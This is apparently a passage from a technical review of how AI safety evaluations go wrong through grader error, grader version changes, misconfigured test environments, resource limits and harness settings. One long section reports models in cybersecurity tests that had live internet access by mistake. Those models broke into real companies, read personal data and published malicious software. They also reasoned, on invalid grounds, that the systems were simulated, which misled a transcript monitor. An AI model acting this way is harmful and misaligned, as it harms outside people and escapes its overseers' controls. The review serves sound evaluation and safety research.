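A team that switched from the first grader to the second would report that attacks succeed about half as often, even though the tested model hadn't changed. If two models graded their own responses with these error rates, one would look almost twice as vulnerable as the other.

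False alarms matter more when failures are rare. With *p* = 0.01, the first grader would give a failure rate of 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and most of the answers it flagged would be harmless. Low failure rates are common in safety tests because developers try to make harmful answers rare.

Evaluators who know a grader's error rates can reverse the formula:

*p* = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

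Evaluators need human labels for a sample of answers to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If these add up to 1, the grader flags harmless answers as often as harmful ones, so its verdicts contain no information about which answers are harmful. The formula that corrects for grader error then has a denominator of zero.

Some graders may be close to that point on adversarial tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked language-model graders against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance and substantially overestimated how often attacks succeeded. One cause is that attacks can distort a model's answers until they no longer resemble the harmful text the graders learned to recognise. An attack can then raise its measured success rate by producing strange text that the grader wrongly marks as harmful, much as Llama Guard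 3 marked gibberish as unsafe when Gemma ran without its chat template.

A grader's error rates therefore depend on what it is grading, which can upset comparisons between models. If sensitivity and specificity were the same for every model, a change of grader couldn't reverse a ranking, because any grader better than chance would report a higher rate for the model with the higher *p*. But rankings do reverse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) takes an example from the jailbreak research of Andriushchenko and colleagues:

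| Grader | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

The reversal seems unlikely to be due to chance, given the jump of 40 points, so at least one of these graders probably made different kinds of errors on the two models' answers. The formula can correct a score only if evaluators measure the grader's accuracy on each model's answers separately.

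Other studies also find that graders are not interchangeable. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a defence against multi-turn attacks, verdicts from different graders were positively but only moderately correlated. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders disagreed more on some of its six safety criteria than on others, so two graders that agree on one criterion may disagree on another.

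Failure-First, a small project that tests attacks on AI models, found a serious grading error in its own work. It had graded answers with qwen3:1.7b, a very small model chosen for its speed. In an audit of 20 answers with known labels, the model graded only three correctly. It labeled 58% of the answers "partial" compliance, including plain refusals and harmless exchanges. Automatic format checks had missed the problem because the grader's output was correctly formatted.

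The project then regraded 20 conversations from a multi-turn attack on DeepSeek-R1:

| Measure | First grader | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 30% | 65% |
| Full or partial compliance | 100% | 85% |

The original grader understated one measure and overstated the other, so calling it simply too strict or too lenient would be misleading. The new figures are also uncertain, because with 20 conversations the 95% interval around 65% runs from 43% to 82%, and another small model supplied six of the new grades. Failure-First calls the original grader worse than random because it got three of 20 answers right, while guessing among five labels would get four right on average. A difference of one answer is too small to establish that.

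Like the choice of grader, the cutoff between pass and fail affects the results. garak's detectors return a score from 0 to 1, and the default cutoff for a successful attack is 0.5. Raising the cutoff lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. This makes no difference for a detector that returns only 0 or 1, but it can change many verdicts from a classifier that often returns intermediate scores. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about a score of exactly 0.5, which would count as a hit under one page's definition of the cutoff but not under another's.

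### Models that grade themselves or their relatives

A model that grades its own answers may repeat the mistakes it made when answering. If it doesn't recognise a request as dangerous, it may comply and then fail to recognise its answer as harmful.

Some useful evidence comes from tests of mental health chatbots. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, reran three existing benchmarks with newer models and several graders. One task was to decide whether an answer contained medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. The table shows how often seven of the graders said yes for two models, each of which had answered about 1,000 prompts:

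| Grader | Llama 3.1 8B's answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 9% |

The three graders from other companies found slightly more problems in Llama's answers than in Gemini's. Both Llama graders found fewer, and both Gemini graders, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, found many more. We would expect this pattern if graders favour models from their own family, but it isn't proof. There are no human labels to show which graders were right, and the graders may differ on what counts as medical advice. Llama 3.1 70B also replied "I am not sure" for 9% of the Llama answers. Still, changing only the grader moves Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate between 5% and 39% and changes which of the two models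 looks safer.

Graders may also give higher scores to text that resembles their own. *MentalChat16K* (2025), the original study behind one of these benchmarks, trained seven models on conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, on real interviews, or on both. GPT-4 Turbo almost always gave its highest scores to the versions trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, while Google's Gemini Pro usually preferred those trained on interviews. Human raters often agreed with GPT-4 Turbo, though, so its similarity to GPT-3.5 may not fully explain its scores.

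Self-assessment can work reasonably well. The model in *ShallowDefend* labels each request with its decision, and these labels agreed with outside graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. However, the researchers had used the label as a training signal, and an ordinary model that becomes the grader because an option was left blank has had no such training.

### Replacing a grader with a newer version

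Providers retire models, so evaluators eventually have to replace their graders. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, the graders in *MentalChat16K*, were no longer available when Sprigler and colleagues reran the benchmark, so they used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. These are average scores out of 10 for three of the models:

| Model and quality graded | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
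|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, active listening | 7.77 | 7.11 | 8.08 | 7.12 |
| Mistral-7B, active listening | 5.15 | 3.92 | 7.20 | 2.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, active listening | 2.32 | 2.30 | 5.61 | 1.68 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety | 7.84 | 7.48 | 7.86 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, safety | 5.63 | 5.35 | 7.05 | 4.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, safety | 2.49 | 2.87 | 5.76 | 2.23 |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, so a team that only wanted to know which was best would have reached the same conclusion. But if a team required a fixed safety score of 7, Mistral-7B would pass with the old Gemini grader and fall far short with the new one.

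Sprigler and colleagues attribute the changes to the graders because, they write, the answers were identical. That is doubtful, because the paper also lists a temperature of 0.7 for generating answers to this benchmark and mentions six answers that the models couldn't produce because the questions were too long. If the team generated new answers, these may account for some of the change, but they are unlikely to account for most of the largest drop. That drop was in Mistral-7B's active listening score, which fell by 4.49 points with the Gemini graders but by 1.23 with the GPT graders. Worse answers should have lowered both scores by similar amounts.

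The paper also describes the newer graders as consistently harsher. That is mostly true in this table, but GPT-4.1 gave Llama 2 a higher safety score than GPT-4 Turbo had. A more careful test found no general rule. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, fixed a set of machine-learning research proposals and the exact weights of each grader, and locked the plan for each stage of the study before collecting that stage's grades. They then compared three graders with their successors:

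- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of specially chosen proposals, but on the larger set the difference was small enough to be chance.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

If a new grader is uniformly more lenient, evaluators can adjust the scores. If it ranks the answers differently, they have to regrade the old ones. If it gives nearly everything the same score, its scores are useless. The Mistral upgrade replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Picking that group at random would have replaced about 70%, so the new grader's agreement with the old one was little better than chance.

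The Mistral grader's written output showed no sign of this. All 252 replies that Zhang and Yang checked had a readable score, and the grader still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation. The same version still distinguished good work from bad when grading code reviews, so a grader can pass a check on one kind of test and be useless on another.

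## The test environment: network access, safeguards and resources

The settings of an agent's test environment include network access, tools, passwords, limits on time and memory, and whether the public product's safeguards are on. Evaluators usually describe this environment to the agent in the prompt, but the description is a separate setting and can be false. If evaluators write "You have no internet access" for a machine that has a connection, the harness will still send the sentence, and the run will finish without an error.

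### Open connections in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed an error of this kind on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environment. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access, and neither company knew.

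The test environment had an open network, although a closed one had been requested. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular supplied the machines, so an evaluator who checked only the prompt would have become more confident, wrongly, that the network was closed. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began examining its own cybersecurity tests, and it stopped running them the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents that nobody had noticed, the earliest from April. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything.

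The review had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explained in September that it had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts in its first scan, and the agent had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

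| Model | Runs | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside party's system and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a real company for the fictional target of the same name and accessed its users' data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
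| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered an unrelated company's systems | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |

Less serious errors of this kind may be more common. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that automated checks of its recent internal tests found various misconfigured sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but it doesn't say how many. Models had used these faults, though without compromising any system outside the sandbox.

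The false statement in the prompt could also have misled a monitor. Anthropic tested whether its monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

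### Tasks that became impossible

Two other faults contributed to the incidents. The environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, while the model was working on its task as intended. The model searched for the missing machine and ended up on the public internet. The incident runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the limit was too short for some of them. Neither the limit nor the length of the runs looks wrong on its own, as with the conflicting server parameters in Yin and colleagues' survey.

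In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it an address that another machine was using. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

Giving the model a working way to end a broken task probably matters a great deal. Anthropic replayed the research model's transcript with a new instruction that let it end such a task without a penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A score of zero on a task like this reflects the broken environment, since no model could have scored anything else.

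UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. But UK AISI had connected the agents to the internet deliberately, to give them what a capable human attacker would have.

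The three organisations' incidents therefore had different causes:

| Evaluator | Network the evaluators intended | Network the agents had | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | closed | open | misconfigured machines |
| OpenAI | closed | open | the models exploited an unknown software flaw |
| UK AISI | open | open | no difference |

Only Anthropic's case is a silent configuration error in the network setting. OpenAI's isolation failed under attack, and UK AISI misjudged the risk of a setting it had chosen.

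### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had used an open connection rather than breaking out of the test environment, and Anthropic had told them the connection didn't exist. These exercises normally include realistic details, so a real company's website could look like part of the exercise.

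By September, Anthropic had said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Its later assessment found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic showed Mythos 5's observations to fresh copies of the same model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody asked Mythos 5 during the run. Even without being asked, though, Mythos 5 described what it saw as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions.

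Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from that point. At one decision, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the systems might be real in about 11% of replays. Stronger evidence that they were real raised this to about 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

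Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the model's behaviour. In the unedited replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the evaluators' own message prohibited it.

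In UK AISI's incident, the network was open on purpose, and Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strong evidence that the open connection doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. The misconfigured prompts don't fully explain it either, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

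*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that incident for UK AISI using simulated replicas. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

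METR has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, though the work may take longer. It will have access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review from October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. In August, METR (2026) wrote that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

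The two explanations are compatible. The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, and the alignment failures help explain why most of them carried on after reaching them. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the network had been closed as intended. UK AISI (2026) takes a similar view of its own case and argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

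### What the scores measure

A capture-the-flag score is supposed to measure how often a model can find the flag by attacking the machines in the exercise. An open internet connection can distort the score in either direction. A model might raise its score by finding a published solution or downloading a useful tool, or lower it by spending hours on systems that don't contain the flag. Anthropic doesn't mention a model finding the flag in any of the seven incident runs. If none did, the harness would have recorded seven failures, even though the model had broken into a real organisation's systems each time. Anyone using the score to judge how dangerous these models are would then have underestimated the danger.

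The overall effect on Anthropic's results is unknown. Even if all six runs from the first review had the wrong score, the average over 141,006 runs would change by at most 0.004 percentage points. The effect on a single exercise could be much larger. If Anthropic had run the Opus 4.7 exercise ten times, four wrong scores could have moved its success rate by 40 points. Anthropic hasn't reported in how many runs a model used the connection without breaking into anything, for instance to look up documentation. Those runs would not count as incidents, even though their scores would not come from a closed environment.

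In its July and September accounts, Anthropic doesn't mention correcting, withdrawing or rerunning any published score. It also doesn't say which published results, if any, the affected runs contributed to. UK AISI's report on its own incident covers conduct and security, not scores.

Tests of a model's willingness to cause harm have a different validity problem, because the result may depend on whether the model treats the situation as real. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The percentages therefore combine how willing a model is to cause harm with how readily it concludes that it is in a test.

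This makes the improvement in newer models hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether it comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 often concluded for bad reasons that it was in a simulation, but harmful behaviour in a test doesn't show how often the model would behave that way outside one.

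Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims, because "You do not have internet access" becomes false if somebody misconfigures the network, while "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction. If a model goes online anyway, the evaluators know that it broke a rule without having to work out what it believed. The partners must also state which systems are in scope, confirm that each task is solvable and verify the isolation before every evaluation. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after its incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reports that it could resume most testing in October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning its evaluations.

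### Safeguards on or off

The evaluators deliberately ran the models in Anthropic's and UK AISI's incidents without the developers' safety classifiers, to find out what the models could do. "Without safeguards" can mean more than one thing. The models in Anthropic's incidents had their safety training but no misuse classifiers or monitoring. For some other tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training as well. If a report gives only the model's name, readers can't tell which of these versions the evaluators tested, or whether they tested the public product with all its safeguards on.

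Whether a test runs with the safeguards used in deployment can decide its result. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity classifiers from three of its released models on the transcripts of the first three incidents. All of them triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens. With these classifiers on, the exercises would have ended before the models attacked anything.

Other safeguards would have had less predictable effects. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks each action before it happens. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that transcript looked more like an ordinary exercise, which Anthropic had told the classifier not to block. Evaluators who run a test "with safeguards on" therefore need to specify which safeguards they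 used.

A classifier left on by mistake can make a model look incapable, and one left off can make the public product look more dangerous than it is. Network isolation also matters more when safeguards are off. Anthropic considers testing without the usual safeguards safe only in a properly contained environment, so when the network was open by mistake, nothing else was in place to block the attacks.

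### Memory and time limits

Resource limits rarely endanger anyone, but they can change the same model's score. The best evidence is in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents in this benchmark write programs, install software and run tests inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer's memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends how much of each to allocate for every task.

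Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The cause was that the two systems enforced the benchmark's resource recommendation differently. Software that runs containers has separate settings for the resources it guarantees and the limit at which it shuts a container down. Anthropic's system used the recommended amount for both, so a brief rise in memory use above that amount could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily. Both teams could truthfully have reported that they followed the benchmark's specification.

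To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

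Raising resources to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. The success rate barely changed, because most of the agents that crashed were not on course to solve the task anyway. Raising resources further reduced the crash rate by another 1.6 percentage points and increased the success rate by almost 4. Prevented crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of that increase, so more than half of it came from agents solving tasks they had previously failed without crashing. With more memory, these agents could install large software packages or run demanding tests.

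The memory limit can also favour one model over another. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects whether a comparison rewards low memory use or good use of memory-intensive tools. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a tight limit could make a model look less capable than it would be for an attacker with a better computer.

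The effect varies between benchmarks. Anthropic ran each of 227 problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, ten times per setting. Scores rose steadily with memory, but five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no significance test for this result, and a single run could not reliably detect a difference that small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points in 60,000 runs on a version of the same benchmark. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and matched.

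An environment can also change after its designers finish it, because the outside software it depends on changes. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, lists this among the defects that build up in agent benchmarks. They found faults of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking. Anyone who compares a score from before the fixes with one from after could easily mistake the difference for progress.

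For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also now change the first digit of the version number when they change the memory or time an agent gets. A new first digit means that old results no longer count and evaluators have to run the agents again.

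## How far configuration can move a safety result

Benchmark papers often leave the prompt wording, sampling settings and scoring method partly open, so two careful teams can run the same test on the same model in different ways. In 2026, several researchers measured how much these choices change results by testing models under many configurations. Their findings indicate roughly how far a silent configuration error could move a safety result.

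### Three models in 48 configurations

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks related to alignment. They varied the prompt template (four versions), the sampling (greedy, or temperature 0.3 or 0.7), the number of worked examples in the prompt (0, 3 or 5) and the scoring method.

One scoring method reads the model's written answer, and the other picks the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability. The probability method involves no random draw, so it adds only 12 configurations to the 36 for written answers. That makes 48 per benchmark, except for CrowS-Pairs, which allows only the probability method and so has 12. Three models and five benchmarks give 612 combinations.

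To measure how often the settings change which of two models looks better, Li and colleagues define a flip rate. Let N+ be the number of configurations in which model A scores higher, and N− the number in which model B does. Then

flip rate = min(N+, N−) / number of configurations

Suppose A is ahead in 33 of 48 configurations, B is ahead in 12, and 3 are ties. The flip rate is the share of configurations that reverse the majority order, here 12/48, or 0.25. Two teams that picked different configurations at random would get opposite orders about 35% of the time (2 × 33 × 12 / (48 × 47)). The flip rate can't exceed 0.5, and it is 0 if no configuration reverses the order, even if some produce ties. It ignores margins, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of fifty.

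The table gives the flip rate for the least stable pair of models on each benchmark. Three models can be ranked in six orders, and the last column shows how many of these occurred.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest flip rate | Orders reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | repeating common falsehoods | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias in answers | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | recognising implicit hate speech | 0.354 | 5 |
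| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | preferring stereotyped sentences | 0.250 | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the settings. One ranking appears only at temperature 0.7, which is not a default in any of the harnesses Li and colleagues consulted. The other five can be produced without that temperature or the template that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

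Qwen's TruthfulQA score also ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% across configurations, and changing only the scoring method could shift it by 46.8 points. The scoring method also explains much of the instability in TruthfulQA's rankings. The three models finished in the same order in all 12 configurations that use probabilities, while the highest flip rate in the 36 that use written answers was 0.361.

Some of the lowest scores probably come from configurations that failed outright. All three models have the same minimum, 50.5%, on both ToxiGen and XSTest. A test with two possible answers would give a score like that if the harness recorded the same answer to almost every question.

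Larger models may be less sensitive to configuration on some of these tests. Li and colleagues repeated four of the configurations with Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B. On XSTest, the gap between the best and worst configuration shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8 for Qwen, and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, the gap grew slightly in both families. The study's most striking result, on XSTest, is therefore also the least likely to hold for larger models.

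### The same test in three harnesses

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B through lm-evaluation-harness, Inspect and HELM, a harness from Stanford. They used greedy decoding, no worked examples, 300 questions and the same seed each time.

| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

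The scores differ so much because each harness scored something different. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer. Inspect listed the answers as A, B, C and D and compared the probabilities of the letters. HELM, as Li and colleagues describe it, joined the question and answers and ranked the results. A model might assign a low probability to the text of a true answer because its wording is unusual, yet still pick the right letter when the options are listed together.

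The harnesses also used different chat templates, and each drew its own sample of 300 questions. Sampling chance alone could explain a gap of up to about 8 points, but not 22. A report can therefore give the temperature, the seed and the number of examples and omit the choice that most affects the result.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that the US, UK and Singaporean governments' AI safety institutes got three different results when they ran the mathematics benchmark GSM8K on the same model in late 2024, even though all three gave it eight worked examples. They traced the discrepancy to differences in how they extracted the answers and in their token limits.

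### Questions that flip

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) looked at which questions cause the instability. Twelve models with 3 to 70 billion parameters each answered 3,679 four-option questions from TruthfulQA and three capability benchmarks in 26 configurations. Of these configurations, 24 combined six orders of the options with four prompt formats, and the other two scored the options by probability. Parupudi calls a question robust for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise.

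On average, 85% of the answers that a model got right in the standard configuration were wrong in at least one other. Gemma 4 31B scored 88.0% in the standard configuration, but its scores ranged from 30.6% to 88.6%, where guessing would give 25%. Four models came first in at least one configuration:

| Model | Configurations won | Median lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 181.5 |
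| Qwen3 14B | 8 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 3 |

The last two wins could easily be chance, but the split between Gemma and Qwen is much less likely to be. When Parupudi labelled the options with digits instead of letters, Qwen replaced Gemma at the top for all six orders of the options.

The test was probably measuring compliance with the answer format as well as knowledge, so Qwen's win in the digit format doesn't necessarily mean that it knew more of the answers. The models had only eight tokens for each answer, and the harness marked an answer wrong if it found no valid letter or digit. Qwen also won with only about 62%, compared with Gemma's 88% in the standard format. An evaluator who saw only the scores couldn't separate compliance from knowledge.

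Parupudi also reports that fragile questions account for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard, and concludes that the stable questions don't support the ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 26 chances to flip, few questions stay stable for both models in a pair. Across the ten pairs with a gap, an average of 154 questions do, or 4.2% of the test. If the gaps were spread evenly over all the questions, the fragile ones would account for 95.8% of them, almost exactly what Parupudi found.

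More informative questions tend to be more fragile. Among the 100 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, 96% of the models' results were fragile, compared with 85% over the whole test. Shortening a benchmark to its most informative questions, a common way to save money, may therefore make it more sensitive to settings.

### Scaffolds around a model

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that splits up its work, gives it tools and decides when to call the model again. The most thorough safety study of scaffolds comes from Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, who collected 60,112 scored answers from six leading models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds. The table shows the share of answers that counted as safe, first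 over all the tests and then for two models on sycophancy:

| Scaffold | All models and tests | Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | Llama 4, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 49.0% | 11.0% |
| ReAct (the model reasons and can call simple tools) | 75.1% | 47.2% | 10.8% |
| Multi-agent (a second copy criticises the answer) | 75.0% | 50.2% | 15.6% |
| Map-reduce (the model splits the question into parts, then combines the results) | 68.6% | 32.2% | 29.8% |

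The first two scaffolds barely changed the overall average. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus look much worse and Llama much better, so an evaluator who measured its effect on one model couldn't use that measurement to correct another model's score.

Gringras traced part of the overall drop to missing answer options. When the model split a multiple-choice question into parts, the scaffold usually lost the options without producing an error. In a sample in which half the original questions had options, only 8 of 423 prompts for the parts contained them. Restoring the options on two of the tests recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

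Question format matters even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, five models resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 ranked first in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other. A fixed rule graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the graders.

Scaffolds may matter more for stronger models. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, weaker models often caused harm whichever scaffold they used, while stronger models caused harm on a task with one scaffold but not another. The largest reported effect comes from preliminary experiments OpenAI ran after its models escaped from a test environment in July. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* reports that using the public product's scaffold and system prompt could reduce the models'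 measured tendency to attack systems outside the test's scope more than 100-fold. That figure comes from one evaluation and may not hold for others.

For capability tests, the effect depends heavily on the benchmark. In an example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well the rankings from different scaffolds agree, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

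### How large an error could be, and how often errors happen

These studies vary plausible settings on purpose, so they measure how much an error could matter. They don't measure how often errors happen. The expected damage depends on both:

expected shift = chance of an error × average shift when one occurs

The widest spreads are a poor guide even to the size of the shift an accident would cause. Qwen's best and worst scores on TruthfulQA are 55 points apart, but that is the range across 48 configurations, and a typical accident might change only one setting. Accidents can also be worse than anything in the experiments, because no careful researcher would include a configuration that cuts off the question.

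The choice of models and tests also limits the conclusions. The main comparison in *SafetyRepro* covers only small models and excludes jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. Three of Parupudi's four benchmarks measure capabilities. Gringras tested leading models, but not for dangerous capabilities or scheming against their developers. An attack success rate could be more or less sensitive to settings than the scores in these studies.

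Two of the studies contain real errors, which the researchers disclosed themselves. A review of Li and colleagues' code found eight bugs. The most serious was a default that cut prompts off after 2,048 tokens, so when the worked examples were long, the question never reached the model. Fixing the bugs moved individual scores by as much as 51 points, although the average over all 612 combinations rose by less than one point. Yi's average rose by 3.5 points while Mistral's fell by 1.0, enough to change a close comparison.

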